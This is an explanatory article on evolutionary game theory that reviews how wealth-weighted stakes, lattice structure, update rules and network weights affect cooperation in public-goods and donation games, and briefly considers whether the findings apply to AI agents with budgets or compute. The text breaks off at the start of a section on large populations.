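# Can accumulated wealth sustain cooperation in lattice public-goods games, and does the result apply to AI agents?

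## What is a lattice public-goods game, and what does it mean to weight payoffs by wealth?

A public-goods game is a model of cooperation in which each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pool. The pool grows by a fixed factor, and every member takes an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. In the lattice version, players occupy the sites of a regular grid, play only with those nearby, and occasionally copy the behaviour of a neighbour, usually one who earns more. Biologists, economists and physicists use such models to study how cooperation can last when each individual would earn more by letting others contribute.

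In most of this literature, every player has the same stakes in every round, but in some models the stakes grow with a player's past earnings. Chadefaux and Helbing (2010), in *How Wealth Accumulation Can Promote Cooperation*, found that cooperation then survives, and often takes over, for a much wider range of payoffs. Lee, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation*, explained why this happens on the simplest lattice, a ring of players. Both papers study two-player games, so their results may not carry over to public-goods games, where larger groups share a pool.

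### The group game and its two-player version

In a group of G members, n cooperators contribute 1 unit each and the remaining members, called defectors, contribute nothing. The contributions are multiplied by a factor r and split equally among all G members. A cooperator's payoff is therefore r·n/G − 1, and a defector's is r·n/G. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) use this game as the baseline model of human cooperation in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*.

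With G = 5 and r = 3, a member faces these payoffs:

| Other members who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Withholding earns 0.4 more in every row. A contributed unit turns into 3, but the contributor gets back only a fifth of that, 0.6, and the rest goes to the other four. If all five members withhold for this reason, each earns 0, when they could have earned 2 each by all contributing. The same conflict between individual and group interest arises for any r between 1 and G.

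*Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries* (Hauert and Szabó, 2003) describes the public-goods game as experimenters run it with money. Four players receive $10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they invest and splits the total equally among all four. If everyone invests everything, each player leaves with $20. If one player keeps the $10 and the other three invest everything, that player leaves with $25 and the investors leave with $15 each.

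The donation game is the two-player version. A cooperator pays a cost c so that the partner receives a benefit of 1, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The table shows the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 − c | −c |
| **Defect** | 1 | 0 |

Defecting saves a player c whatever the partner does, but two cooperators earn 1 − c each, while two defectors earn nothing. Since the benefit is 1, c is also the cost-benefit ratio, and higher values make cooperation harder to sustain. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, a 2026 paper on repeated play, notes that as c approaches 1, the joint gain from cooperating vanishes and a cooperative act only transfers payoff from one player to the other.

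Hauert and Szabó give an exact conversion between the two games. In the group of five with r = 3, each contributor gives 0.6 to each of the four others at a net cost of 0.4, or 0.1 per recipient. One round of the group game thus has the same payoffs as a donation game between each pair of members, with a cost-benefit ratio of 0.1/0.6, or one sixth. The conversion assumes that all contributions are the same size, which may not hold when players differ in wealth.

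### The lattice

On a square lattice, each player has four neighbours: above, below, left and right. Modellers usually join opposite edges of the grid so that no player sits at a border. In the donation game, a player plays each neighbour separately and adds up the four payoffs.

The public-goods game is played in groups. Usually, each site is the centre of a group of five, made up of that site and its four neighbours. The groups overlap, so each player belongs to five of them, one centred on its own site and four centred on its neighbours. *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* (2025) defines this arrangement formally. A cooperator contributes in all five groups. With r = 3, a cooperator deep inside a cluster (a connected patch of players with the same strategy) earns 2 in each group, for a total of 10. A lone cooperator among defectors loses 0.4 in each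 group, for a total of −2.

Because of these groups, a player's payoff depends on its four neighbours and on eight players two steps away. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, describe this as an effective link between players whom the grid does not connect directly. Results about pairs may therefore fail for groups on a lattice, even though the pairwise and group games can be converted into each other within a single group.

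Lee and colleagues do most of their analysis in one dimension, on a ring where each player has two neighbours. A cluster of cooperators is an unbroken stretch of the ring, and it meets defectors only at two boundaries, one at each end.

### How players copy one another

Players in these models change strategy only by copying other players, without planning ahead. The update rule determines whom they copy and how reliably.

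Under the simplest rule, each player compares its latest payoff with its neighbours' and copies the strategy of the highest earner, or keeps its own if nobody did better. The rule involves no randomness. Nowak and May used it in their 1992 lattice model, and Chadefaux and Helbing use it too.

Many other models make copying probabilistic. A player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with a probability that rises with the payoff difference. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) gives a widely used form, the Fermi rule:

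probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (neighbour's payoff − own payoff)))

If the two payoffs are equal, the player copies the neighbour with probability one half. A player may also copy a neighbour who did worse, though this is less likely. Hauert and Szabó use a stricter variant in which players copy only neighbours who did better, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

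Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, study death-birth updating, in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the site with their own strategy. Neighbours with higher payoffs are more likely to win. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, point out that the same step can represent learning, with a random player reconsidering its strategy and choosing a neighbour to imitate. In both interpretations, the player's own payoff doesn't affect the result. Lee and colleagues use a version of this rule on a ring, where only two neighbours compete. The probability that one of them wins follows the same curve as the Fermi rule, but it depends on the difference between the two neighbours' payoffs.

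The rule players use to update their strategies can decide whether cooperation evolves. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier results for two-player games on networks. Under death-birth updating, cooperation evolves if the benefit is large enough relative to the cost. When players instead compare themselves with one random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. These results hold for weak selection, where payoffs only slightly influence copying.

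### Selection strength and fixation

The number β in the Fermi rule is the selection strength. At β = 0 the probability of copying is 1/2 regardless of payoffs, and as β grows the higher earner's strategy almost always prevails. Physicists treat β as an inverse temperature, so low β, or noisy copying, is also called high temperature. A payoff lead of 1 gives a copying probability of about 0.52 at β = 0.1, 0.73 at β = 1 and more than 0.999 at β = 10.

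The effect of β depends on the size of the payoffs. Lee and colleagues mostly set β to 100, but a single payoff in their model is at most about a hundredth of a player's wealth, so selection is not as close to perfect as that value suggests. If all players are equally rich, a lead of one full benefit again gives a probability of only 0.73.

Copying cannot introduce a strategy that nobody plays, as the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes, so nothing changes once every player cooperates or every player defects. This end state is called fixation. In a finite population with random copying, chance alone can cause it. Nowak and colleagues observe that even when two types are equally successful, one eventually takes over.

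Papers measure the success of cooperation differently, which affects comparisons between them. Lee and colleagues record the share of simulation runs that end with all players cooperating, and they place the critical value of c where half the runs do so. Chadefaux and Helbing turn one randomly chosen player into a defector after each round, so full cooperation cannot last, and they count cooperation as dominant when more than 99% of players cooperate at the end. Studies of public-goods games more often report the long-run share of cooperators. According to the 2013 review by Perc and colleagues, measuring that share takes lattices of 200 to 1,600 sites per side, since a strategy can die out by chance on smaller ones.

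### What wealth adds

In the standard models, a player's past earnings don't affect the stakes of later rounds. With wealth weighting, they do. Each player has a wealth, which starts at 1 in the model of Lee and colleagues and changes with each round's gains and losses. The payoffs of an encounter are the entries of the donation-game table multiplied by a stake, which in both of the main papers is a fraction ε of the poorer player's wealth. If ε is 0.01 and the poorer player has a wealth of 2, the stake is 0.02, and two cooperators earn 0.02 × (1 − c) each.

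Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number m leaves the dilemma unchanged, because defecting saves m·c and mutual cooperation still beats mutual defection. Scaling all the games on the lattice by the same factor also changes little. Under copy-the-best, the highest earner stays the same. Under the Fermi rule, only selection strength changes, as *Evolutionary game theory* explains, so doubling all payoffs has the same effect as doubling β. Lee and colleagues remove even this effect by dividing payoffs by the updating player's wealth. In their model, a population that grows richer at the same rate everywhere behaves just as it did when it was poor. Any effect of wealth weighting must therefore come from differences in wealth between players.

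For example, suppose c is 0.6 and a player compares two neighbours after one game each. One neighbour defected against a cooperator for a stake of 1 and earned 1. The other cooperated with a cooperator for a stake of 10 and earned 10 × 0.4 = 4. In each game, defecting would have earned the neighbour more than cooperating. But the cooperator earned more than the defector, so cooperation spreads. If the stakes were reversed, defection would spread even more easily than usual. Wealth weighting helps cooperators only if they are the ones who become rich and have rich partners.

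When a player changes strategy, its wealth stays with the site. Lee and colleagues use a "death-birth" update, but it replaces only the strategy, so a site that switches to defection after a long time cooperating keeps what it earned through cooperation. This is a modelling choice. Hauert and Szabó, whose model has no wealth weighting, reset a player's score whenever it switches. In both main wealth papers, copying depends on recent payoffs rather than on wealth. Chadefaux and Helbing also tried letting players copy the neighbour with the greatest total wealth, and got much the same results.

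Wealth weighting sets how much each game is worth, but wealth can instead determine who plays. In *Individual wealth-based selection supports cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Chen and Szolnoki (2016) let players take part only if their wealth exceeds a threshold. To weight a group's payoffs, a modeller must decide how the different wealths of five members set the stakes of one pool. Lee and colleagues leave the extension to groups for future work.

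### Wealth as compute, budget or capability

For AI agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions), wealth could mean computing power, a budget or capability, but none of these necessarily fits the definition of wealth in the lattice game.

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, give an example in which agents spend accumulated wealth on computation. They placed six agents in a simulated world where each began with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day and used another 0.08 units on every call to its language model. Solving a task earned 14, 22 or 34 units, and an agent with no energy left dropped out. The rewards were the same for rich and poor agents, so an agent's balance affected how long it could continue but not the stakes of its actions.

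In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, and each agent had $100 to spend. This budget limits the size of a deal, much as the poorer player's wealth does on the lattice. Anthropic also varied the agents' capability by randomly assigning them the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. This advantage moved money from one side of the deal to the other, whereas wealth weighting multiplies both sides' payoffs by the same number. Because the assignment was random, an agent's capability also did not depend on its earlier deals.

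*Agentic Inequality* (2025) likewise warns that gaps in capability could leave the weaker party worse off. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving agents equal amounts of currency to bid for resources such as computing power. That would reproduce the equal starting wealth of the lattice models, but would not by itself make later stakes depend on earlier success. The question for AI agents is whether cooperative agents would become more common if their compute, budget or capability grew with past payoffs and raised the stakes of later encounters.

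## How do clusters of cooperators survive when wealth plays no part?

Cooperators on a lattice can survive because they mostly interact with one another. A cooperator at the edge of a cluster has cooperating neighbours behind it and on either side, while the defector facing it has mostly defectors around it. Perc and colleagues note that players in the interior of a cluster avoid exploitation altogether. Whether the cluster grows or shrinks therefore depends on who earns more along its boundary, which can be worked out by counting neighbours when every encounter has the same stakes.

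### Nowak and May's model

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May studied players on a square lattice. Each player has eight neighbours, on the squares a chess king could reach in one move. Each player also plays against itself, which makes nine games per round. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns b, and all other payoffs are 0. After each round, all players update at the same time using the copy-the-best rule.

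The temptation to defect, b, is greater than 1. A cooperator who meets a defector loses nothing in this model, so b does not convert into the cost-benefit ratio c of the donation game. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the lattice game behaves qualitatively the same if that cooperator loses a small amount.

The first case is a long, straight boundary between cooperators and defectors. A cooperator at the edge meets nine players, counting itself. Six of them cooperate, so it earns 6. The defector opposite meets three cooperators and earns 3b, so it switches to cooperation if 6 > 3b, that is, if b < 2. The edge cooperators keep cooperating because the cooperators just behind them earn 9.

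A 3×3 block of defectors among cooperators grows to 5×5 in a single round if b > 1.8. A defector at a corner of the block touches five cooperators and earns 5b. Each of the 16 cooperators around the block touches a corner, and compares the 5b earned there with the 9 earned by cooperators one step further out. All 16 switch to defection if 5b > 9.

For b between 1.8 and 2, both conditions hold. Defectors gain ground at corners and cooperators along straight edges, so neither side eliminates the other. Clusters of cooperators keep growing, colliding and breaking apart. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a tutorial that rebuilds the model with b = 1.85, reports a long-run share of cooperators of about 0.318 for most starting conditions.

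The window depends on the details of the game. *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) mostly leaves out the game against oneself. Without that game, an edge cooperator earns 5 instead of 6 and an interior one earns 8 instead of 9. This moves the window to between 1.6 and 1.67, where about 30% of players cooperate.

Alfaro and Sanjuán (2023), in *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, replicated the original window on lattices of up to 999×999 sites. They ran pairs of simulations that started out identical except for one player's strategy. Inside the window, the two patterns drifted apart until they had no more in common than two random patterns with the same share of cooperators. Outside it, they stayed identical or nearly so. The share of cooperators was the same in both runs, so the model predicts how many players cooperate much better than which ones. Above b = 2,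 defectors took over completely.

Cooperators need a cluster to begin with. According to Nowak, a single cooperator among defectors always disappears in one step. *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, 2002) describes a run on a lattice with four neighbours per player, starting from a random arrangement in which half of the players cooperated. Cooperators soon held only a few small islands, which then expanded until cooperators were in the majority.

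The same kind of count works for the donation game with four neighbours. A cooperator on a straight boundary earns 3 − 4c and the defector opposite earns 1, so the cooperator earns more if c < 1/2. A cooperator at the corner of a square cluster has only two cooperating neighbours and earns 2 − 4c, which exceeds the adjacent defector's payoff of 1 only if c < 1/4. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, gives a general form of this corner condition and finds that it roughly matches the range in which a lattice helps cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma.

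### The same count in public-goods groups

In the public-goods game on a square lattice, each player belongs to five groups, so the count of cooperators must include all five. The table gives the number of cooperators in each group for two players facing each other across a straight boundary.

| Centre of the group | Cooperators in the edge cooperator's group | Cooperators in the edge defector's group |
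|---|---|---|
| The player itself | 4 | 1 |
| Neighbour on the left | 4 | 1 |
| Neighbour on the right | 4 | 1 |
| Neighbour behind | 5 | 0 |
| Neighbour across the boundary | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **18** | **7** |

Each contribution gives every member of the group r/5, and a cooperator contributes five times. The edge cooperator therefore earns 18r/5 − 5 and the edge defector earns 7r/5. The cooperator earns more once r exceeds 25/11, or about 2.27 (own calculation).

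*Cooperation in regular lattices* (Flores, Amaral and colleagues, 2022) contains a formula that leads to the same number. The formula combines a player's five groups into one large neighbourhood. The player's own contribution counts five times, those of its four neighbours and the four diagonal sites count twice each, and those of the four sites two steps away in a straight line count once each.

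In simulations, cooperators need much more than 2.27. The usual figures for this game at intermediate selection strength are 3.74 for cooperators to survive and 5.49 for them to eliminate defectors. The shape of real boundaries and the noise in copying contribute to the gap.

Boundaries in a simulation rarely stay straight for long. When part of the cooperators' front advances by one row, it leaves a step in the boundary. The defector in the inner corner of the step has cooperators on two sides and earns 2r. The cooperator at the outer corner has defectors on two sides and earns 3r − 5, so it earns more than the defector only if r > 5 (own calculation).

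At r = 3, for example, an edge cooperator on a straight boundary earns 5.8 and the defector opposite earns 4.2. At the step, the corner cooperator earns 4 and the defector beside it earns 6. That defector also borders a cooperator earning 7 in the row behind the step. It can therefore spread defection to the corner cooperator or adopt cooperation from the other, depending on which pair compares payoffs first. Cooperators have the advantage along straight stretches but defectors have it at corners, as in Nowak and May's model.

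Alfaro and Sanjuán simulated this game with a rule under which a player copies a randomly chosen neighbour only if that neighbour earned at least as much, with ties going to cooperation. The share of cooperators rose in jumps as r increased, first at r = 25/7 (about 3.57). They traced the first jump to an arrangement in which a cooperator earns 16r/5 − 5 and the defector next to it earns 9r/5. Flores and colleagues also give 25/7 as the value above which all the cooperators on a cluster's border can spread.

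The shape of boundaries thus seems to account for most of the gap, since it raises the threshold from 2.27 to about 3.57 even when copying has almost no noise. Noise would account for the remaining rise to 3.74. It can make a cooperator at the edge of a cluster defect even where cooperation has the higher payoff, and it also makes boundaries more ragged. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* notes that randomness destroys the straight borders of the deterministic model.

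Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó varied the noise directly in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2009). In groups of five, the value of r that cooperators need to survive falls steadily as copying becomes less noisy. In groups of two, it is lowest at an intermediate noise level. When noise is very low or very high, cooperators in pairs survive only if r exceeds the group size, at which point there is no dilemma. The results differ because groups of five create indirect links between players.

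But noise lowers the threshold for complete cooperation. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4r, and each of its neighbours earns 23r/5 − 5, so the defector earns more until r reaches 25/3, or about 8.33. Alfaro and Sanjuán find that the last defectors disappear at this value, although hardly any are left well before that. With noisy copying, a lone defector can switch by chance despite earning more. Once the last one has switched, no defectors are left to copy, which probably explains why cooperators take over completely at r = 5.49 in the noisier simulations.

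The lattice still helps cooperators considerably. When Flores and colleagues replaced fixed neighbours with players drawn at random from the whole population at every step, cooperation survived only for r > 5, where the dilemma has disappeared. With fixed neighbours, cooperation survives above a threshold of r between 3.57 and 3.74, depending on the noise.

Even above the threshold, cooperators need large enough clusters at the start to survive. In the same study, simulations at r = 4 with almost no noise each began with one cluster of cooperators among defectors. Clusters of up to three cooperators always died out. When a larger cluster survived, cooperators eventually made up about 54% of the population. In a population that began with 10% cooperators scattered at random, large clusters were too rare and cooperation disappeared.

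### The benefit-to-cost rule

These thresholds apply to particular lattices and copying rules. Ohtsuki and colleagues found a more general condition for death-birth updating. If a cooperator gives up c to provide each of its k neighbours with a benefit b, selection favours cooperation when b/c > k. "Favours" means that a single cooperator among defectors is more likely to take over the population than it would be if payoffs had no influence.

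The rule follows from the competition for an empty site. Suppose a player has died, and one of its neighbours is a cooperator and another a defector. Cooperators tend to have other cooperators nearby, because neighbouring players often descend from the same ancestor. In a large population, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, which gives it an extra b. It also loses c for each of its k neighbours. The cooperator is therefore more likely to fill the site if b > kc.

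With b set to 1, as in the donation game, the condition becomes c < 1/k. On a square lattice with four neighbours, this gives c < 1/4, which matches the corner condition but comes from a different argument. With eight neighbours the limit is 1/8. On a ring it is 1/2, which is the benchmark for the wealth-weighted ring of Lee and colleagues.

The rule holds under fairly narrow conditions. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, lists them as death-birth updating, weak selection, and a large, sparse network in which everyone has the same number of equally strong links. Changing the update rule changes the result:

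- If a player may also keep its own strategy, with a probability that depends on its own payoff, the condition becomes b/c > k + 2. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* gives this version, which it calls imitation updating.
- If selection instead acts on who reproduces, and the offspring then replaces a random neighbour, no ratio of benefit to cost is high enough on such a network. In this case a cooperator's neighbours use the benefit they receive to compete against it.

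The rule therefore does not predict what happens in Nowak and May's model, where selection is as strong as possible. It also does not predict how many players cooperate in the long run. A single cooperator in a population of N would have only a 1/N chance of taking over if selection were neutral, so a strategy can have a better chance than that and still fail most of the time.

### Does cooperation depend on everyone updating at once?

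In Nowak and May's model, all players change strategy at the same moment. Huberman and Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that real societies rarely have a clock that makes everyone act together. They repeated one of the original experiments, which starts with a single defector in the middle of a 99×99 lattice of cooperators. With simultaneous updating, they obtained the same shifting pattern of cooperators and defectors as Nowak and May. When players updated one at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. The same happened from any starting point that included at least one defector.

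Counting neighbours shows why (own calculation). Take a straight boundary with b between 1.8 and 2, and suppose one edge defector switches to cooperation before the others. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three, so they earn 4b, which is more than 7.2. The highest-earning cooperator next to the new one earns only 7, so the new cooperator goes back to defecting at its next turn. With simultaneous updating, all the edge defectors switch at once, so no new cooperator is left between two defectors.

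When players take turns, then, a straight edge of cooperators can advance only if 4b < 7, or b < 1.75. Defectors still gain at corners when b > 1.8, so there is no longer any value of b at which both sides gain ground.

This supports Huberman and Glance's result for the values of b that made the model famous, but it also suggests that cooperation could survive at lower values. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May similarly replied in 1994 that cooperators and defectors can coexist without simultaneous updating. Doebeli and Hauert (2005) review the debate and later work in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*. They conclude that cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma is robust, but that the range of payoffs that allows it depends on the update rule.

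Hauert tested a wide range of two-player games, with four and with eight neighbours, and found that the share of cooperators was almost the same whether players updated together or in random order. The share depended more on how reliably players copied the best scorer. Even under copy-the-best, spatial structure helped cooperators in only a small range of prisoner's dilemmas, and cooperators could hardly survive when players chose whom to copy with a probability proportional to payoff. His runs lasted only 48 generations on a 51×51 lattice, and he warns that this tends to overstate the share of the rarer strategy.

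The public-goods thresholds do not depend on simultaneous updating. Szolnoki and colleagues, Flores and colleagues, and Alfaro and Sanjuán let one randomly chosen pair of neighbours compare payoffs at a time, and cooperators survived in all three studies.

Huberman and Glance also tested what happens when players update one at a time but compare payoffs from some time ago. The longer the delay, the more players cooperated in the long run. Past payoffs can therefore affect the outcome even when the stakes never change.

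### The snowdrift game

Another objection concerns the choice of game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and each can shovel (cooperate) or wait (defect). Clearing the road adds b to each driver's payoff. Shoveling subtracts c from the payoff of a driver who does it alone, or c/2 from each if both shovel. With b = 1 and c = 0.6, each driver earns 0.7 if both shovel. If only one shovels, that driver earns 0.4 and the other earns 1. If both wait, they earn nothing.

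In this game, a player who meets a defector earns 0.4 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so cooperation survives even without a lattice. Doebeli and Hauert give the stable share of cooperators in a population where everyone can meet everyone as 1 − c/(2b − c), which is 57% in this example.

Hauert and Doebeli reported in 2004 that putting the snowdrift game on a lattice often lowers the share of cooperators and can even eliminate cooperation. In this game, a player's best response is to do the opposite of its opponent, so it gains less from having neighbours who act as it does. Hauert had already found that space usually reduces cooperation in games of this type but can also increase it, depending on the payoffs and the update rule.

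This result limits the lattice argument but does not contradict the findings for the prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game, cooperators die out when everyone can meet everyone, so a lattice cannot leave them worse off. The same is true of the public-goods game when r is smaller than the group size. Before applying the lattice results to a real case, one would have to show that defecting is the better choice even against a defector. If a person would do the work alone rather than see it left undone, the case is closer to a snowdrift game, and local interaction may reduce cooperation.

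### Irregular and weighted networks

Most real networks are less uniform than a lattice. Some members have many more contacts than the rest, and some contacts are much more frequent than others. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* notes that Allen and colleagues extended the benefit-to-cost rule to more general networks, for which they calculate a critical ratio of benefit to cost.

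For a given average number of links, networks usually need a higher ratio if the links are unevenly distributed. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, found that this disadvantage can be reversed by making each link's strength inversely proportional to the product of its two players' numbers of links. A link between two players with two links each is 25 times as strong as one between two hubs with ten links each. A link's strength determines both how much the two players interact and how likely they are to copy each other.

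These weights lowered the threshold for cooperation in both the donation game and the public-goods game, and they could make uneven networks support cooperation better than even ones. The researchers tested the idea on 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones, including email, collaboration and Facebook networks. Their theory assumes death-birth updating and weak selection. They also left out some of the correlation between neighbours' strategies to keep the mathematics manageable, so they checked the theory's predictions against simulations and exact results.

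Chowdhury studied the harder case in which selection acts on who reproduces. In this case, cooperation never has the advantage on regular networks with links of equal strength. He proved that varying the strengths of the links can favour cooperation at a chosen benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) above 1 on any network with at least six sites and a path that visits all of them, provided that selection is weak. If the benefit does not exceed the cost, no choice of strengths gives cooperators an advantage.

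The proof relies on protected sites. The link strengths are set so that a protected site often passes its strategy to the sites around it but rarely receives one from them. The surrounding sites come to match it, and together they form a lasting group. Two such groups can compete as units. Members of a cooperating group earn close to b − c and members of a defecting group earn close to 0, so the cooperating group has the advantage whenever b > c.

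Such a group needs a protected site and at least two followers, which is why the construction needs six sites. On a path of five sites, b/c must exceed 7 even with the best possible link strengths, if the first cooperator is equally likely to appear at any site. The advantage at low b/c also requires extreme differences between strong and weak links. As these differences grow, players almost always copy others who already share their strategy, so a takeover can take a very long time.

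In both studies, the strength of each link is fixed in advance and stays the same however much the players earn.

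## Do cooperators gain when wealth accumulates?

Chadefaux and Helbing simulated wealth-weighted games on a square lattice and found that cooperators often took over. In a typical run, cooperators almost disappeared at first, then recovered because a few clusters of them survived long enough to grow rich.

### The poorer-party rule

When two players meet, each invests a fraction ε of the poorer one's wealth. The payoff to each player is

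ε × (wealth of the poorer player) × (entry in the payoff table)

In the table, two cooperators receive R each and two defectors receive P each. If only one player defects, the defector receives T and the cooperator receives S.

In Chadefaux and Helbing's example, a player worth 100 meets one worth 2, and both invest 2ε. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator's wealth changes by 2εS and the defector's by 2εT, whichever is richer. The idea is that people on middle incomes can't enter deals worth millions, and that a rich player shouldn't be able to push a poor one into debt.

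In the default settings, ε = 1, R = 1, T = 2 and S = P = 0, so nobody can lose wealth. A defector who exploits a cooperator gains twice the stake, while the cooperator gains nothing. As in Nowak and May's model, these payoffs therefore don't correspond to any cost-benefit ratio c.

The simulations place 10,000 players on a 100×100 lattice with opposite edges joined. Half of the players, chosen at random, start as cooperators. In each round, every player plays its four neighbours and adds the gains to its wealth, which cannot fall below 1. All players then update at once under the copy-the-best rule, comparing only that round's gains. Finally, one randomly chosen player becomes a defector if it isn't one already. Each run lasts 1,000 rounds, and the results for each set of payoffs are averages over 100 runs.

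### Collapse and recovery

In a typical run, the number of cooperators falls sharply within four rounds, leaving only a few clusters. By round 50 these clusters are expanding, and by round 400 they have taken over the lattice.

The default payoffs explain why the collapse is so fast (own calculation). If everyone starts with a wealth of 1, a cooperator gains at most 4 in the first round, when all four neighbours cooperate. A defector gains 6 with three cooperating neighbours and 8 with four, so every cooperator next to such a defector switches to defection. When half the players are cooperators and positions are random, about two thirds of cooperators are next to at least one such defector and switch in the first round.

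But these defectors can't repeat their success in the next round. A defector that gained 8 had the highest possible score, so all four of its neighbours copy it. It then has nobody to exploit and gains nothing, and its wealth stays at 9 until a neighbour cooperates again.

Meanwhile, a cooperator whose four neighbours are also cooperators and at least as rich gains four times its own wealth in every round. Its wealth goes from 1 to 5, then 25, then 125. Suppose a cooperator worth 125 is at the edge of its cluster, next to three equally rich cooperators and one defector worth 9. The cooperator gains 375 and the defector gains 18. Even with four such cooperators around it, the defector would gain only 72, because its low wealth limits the stake of each game.

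Chadefaux and Helbing explain the recovery in the same way. Other cooperators sheltered the survivors in the first rounds, and the survivors' wealth then brings them large gains from one another. When S is negative, they lose only a little to defectors because most defectors are poor by then.

### Three measures of success

The researchers varied T and S while keeping R at 1 and P at 0, and compared the results with the same game at fixed stakes. They used three measures because an average cooperator share of 50% could mean that half the players cooperate in every run or that everyone cooperates in half of the runs.

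| Measure | With fixed stakes | With wealth-weighted stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of cooperators over the last 100 rounds | Low whenever T is above 1 | High for a much wider range of payoffs |
| Survival: runs in which at least 1% of players cooperate at the end | None when T is close to 2 and S close to −1 | Fails rarely, and only at the most extreme payoffs |
| Domination: runs that end with more than 99% cooperators | Rare in the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game | Fails only for extreme versions of the prisoner's dilemma |

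The most important change is that cooperators come to dominate, because on a lattice without accumulated wealth they often survive only as a minority. The change also occurs in the snowdrift game, where a lattice can reduce cooperation without accumulated wealth.

To compare these results with the donation game, one can divide its payoffs by 1 − c, so that mutual cooperation yields 1. This gives T = 1/(1 − c) and S = −c/(1 − c). At c = 1/2, T is 2 and S is −1, which is the harshest corner of the range that Chadefaux and Helbing simulated (own calculation). Near that corner, cooperation can survive when stakes depend on wealth, but never does when stakes are fixed. They simulated no donation games with c above 1/2, so their simulations can't confirm the results that Lee and colleagues obtained on a ring at higher values of c.

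### The size of the stake

Cooperation became more likely as ε increased to about 1, but further increases made little difference. At ε = 0.01, past gains add little to the stakes of later rounds. Brede (2013), in *Short Versus Long Term Benefits and the Evolution of Cooperation*, interprets the result to mean that cooperation is strongly supported when players risk all their wealth and rather weakly supported when they risk a small part of it.

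A stake of ε = 1 is extreme, because each player plays four games per round and can stake its full wealth in each. If S is −1/2, a cooperator facing four equally rich defectors loses twice what it owns, and the wealth floor resets its wealth to 1 (own calculation). The poorer-party rule prevents debt only if ε is small enough for a player's wealth to cover its losses from all the games in a round. Lee and colleagues calculate that ε must be below 1/32 in their version of the model on a square lattice, where players meet several times per round, and they use 0.01. Chadefaux and Helbing's strongest results therefore come from stakes that few real investors would accept and that are possible only because of the wealth floor.

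### Copying by total wealth

The model gave similar results when players copied their richest neighbour, but this version contains a second mechanism that can help cooperators. Brede found that mechanism when he kept all stakes fixed and let players judge their neighbours by a weighted record of past payoffs.

With fixed stakes and noisy copying, cooperators survived at much stronger temptations to defect if players took past payoffs into account. When the past counted slightly more than the present, cooperators could take over at every strength of the dilemma tested. Counting past payoffs helps cooperators because it delays the copying of defectors. A defector who starts to exploit the edge of a cluster of cooperators earns more than the cooperators there, but their records still include the rounds when other cooperators surrounded them. For a while they look more successful than the defector,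 so their neighbours don't copy it.

This advantage shrank when players could also copy each other's way of judging success. Defectors then came to rely on recent payoffs and cooperators on long-term averages, and the two coexisted.

Cooperation is therefore weak evidence for the effect of wealth-weighted stakes when players copy others based on total wealth. The main version of the model provides better evidence because players compare only the last round's gains, so a good record helps only by raising the stakes.

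### Eight neighbours

Chadefaux and Helbing also let each player interact with the eight surrounding players instead of four, and cooperators often did even better. Cooperators whose neighbours all cooperate are rarer with eight neighbours. When half the players start as cooperators, placed at random, the probability that all of a player's neighbours cooperate is 1/16 with four neighbours but only 1/256 with eight. But once such a cluster exists, its central player profits from twice as many games and the cluster resists invasion better.

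Wealth may not be responsible for all of this improvement. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, ran comparable simulations with fixed stakes and the same 10,000 players, half-and-half start and copy-the-best rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lattice raised cooperation notably when each player had eight neighbours but had only a slight effect when each had four.

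Roca and colleagues attribute the difference to clustering, the chance that two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. This chance is zero with four neighbours and about 0.43 with eight. With eight neighbours, a player who has just switched to cooperation usually borders several members of the cluster it joined, not only the one it copied. Isolating the effect of wealth would require comparing fixed and wealth-weighted stakes on the eight-neighbour lattice, but Chadefaux and Helbing present only wealth-weighted results for that lattice.

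### Why large populations help

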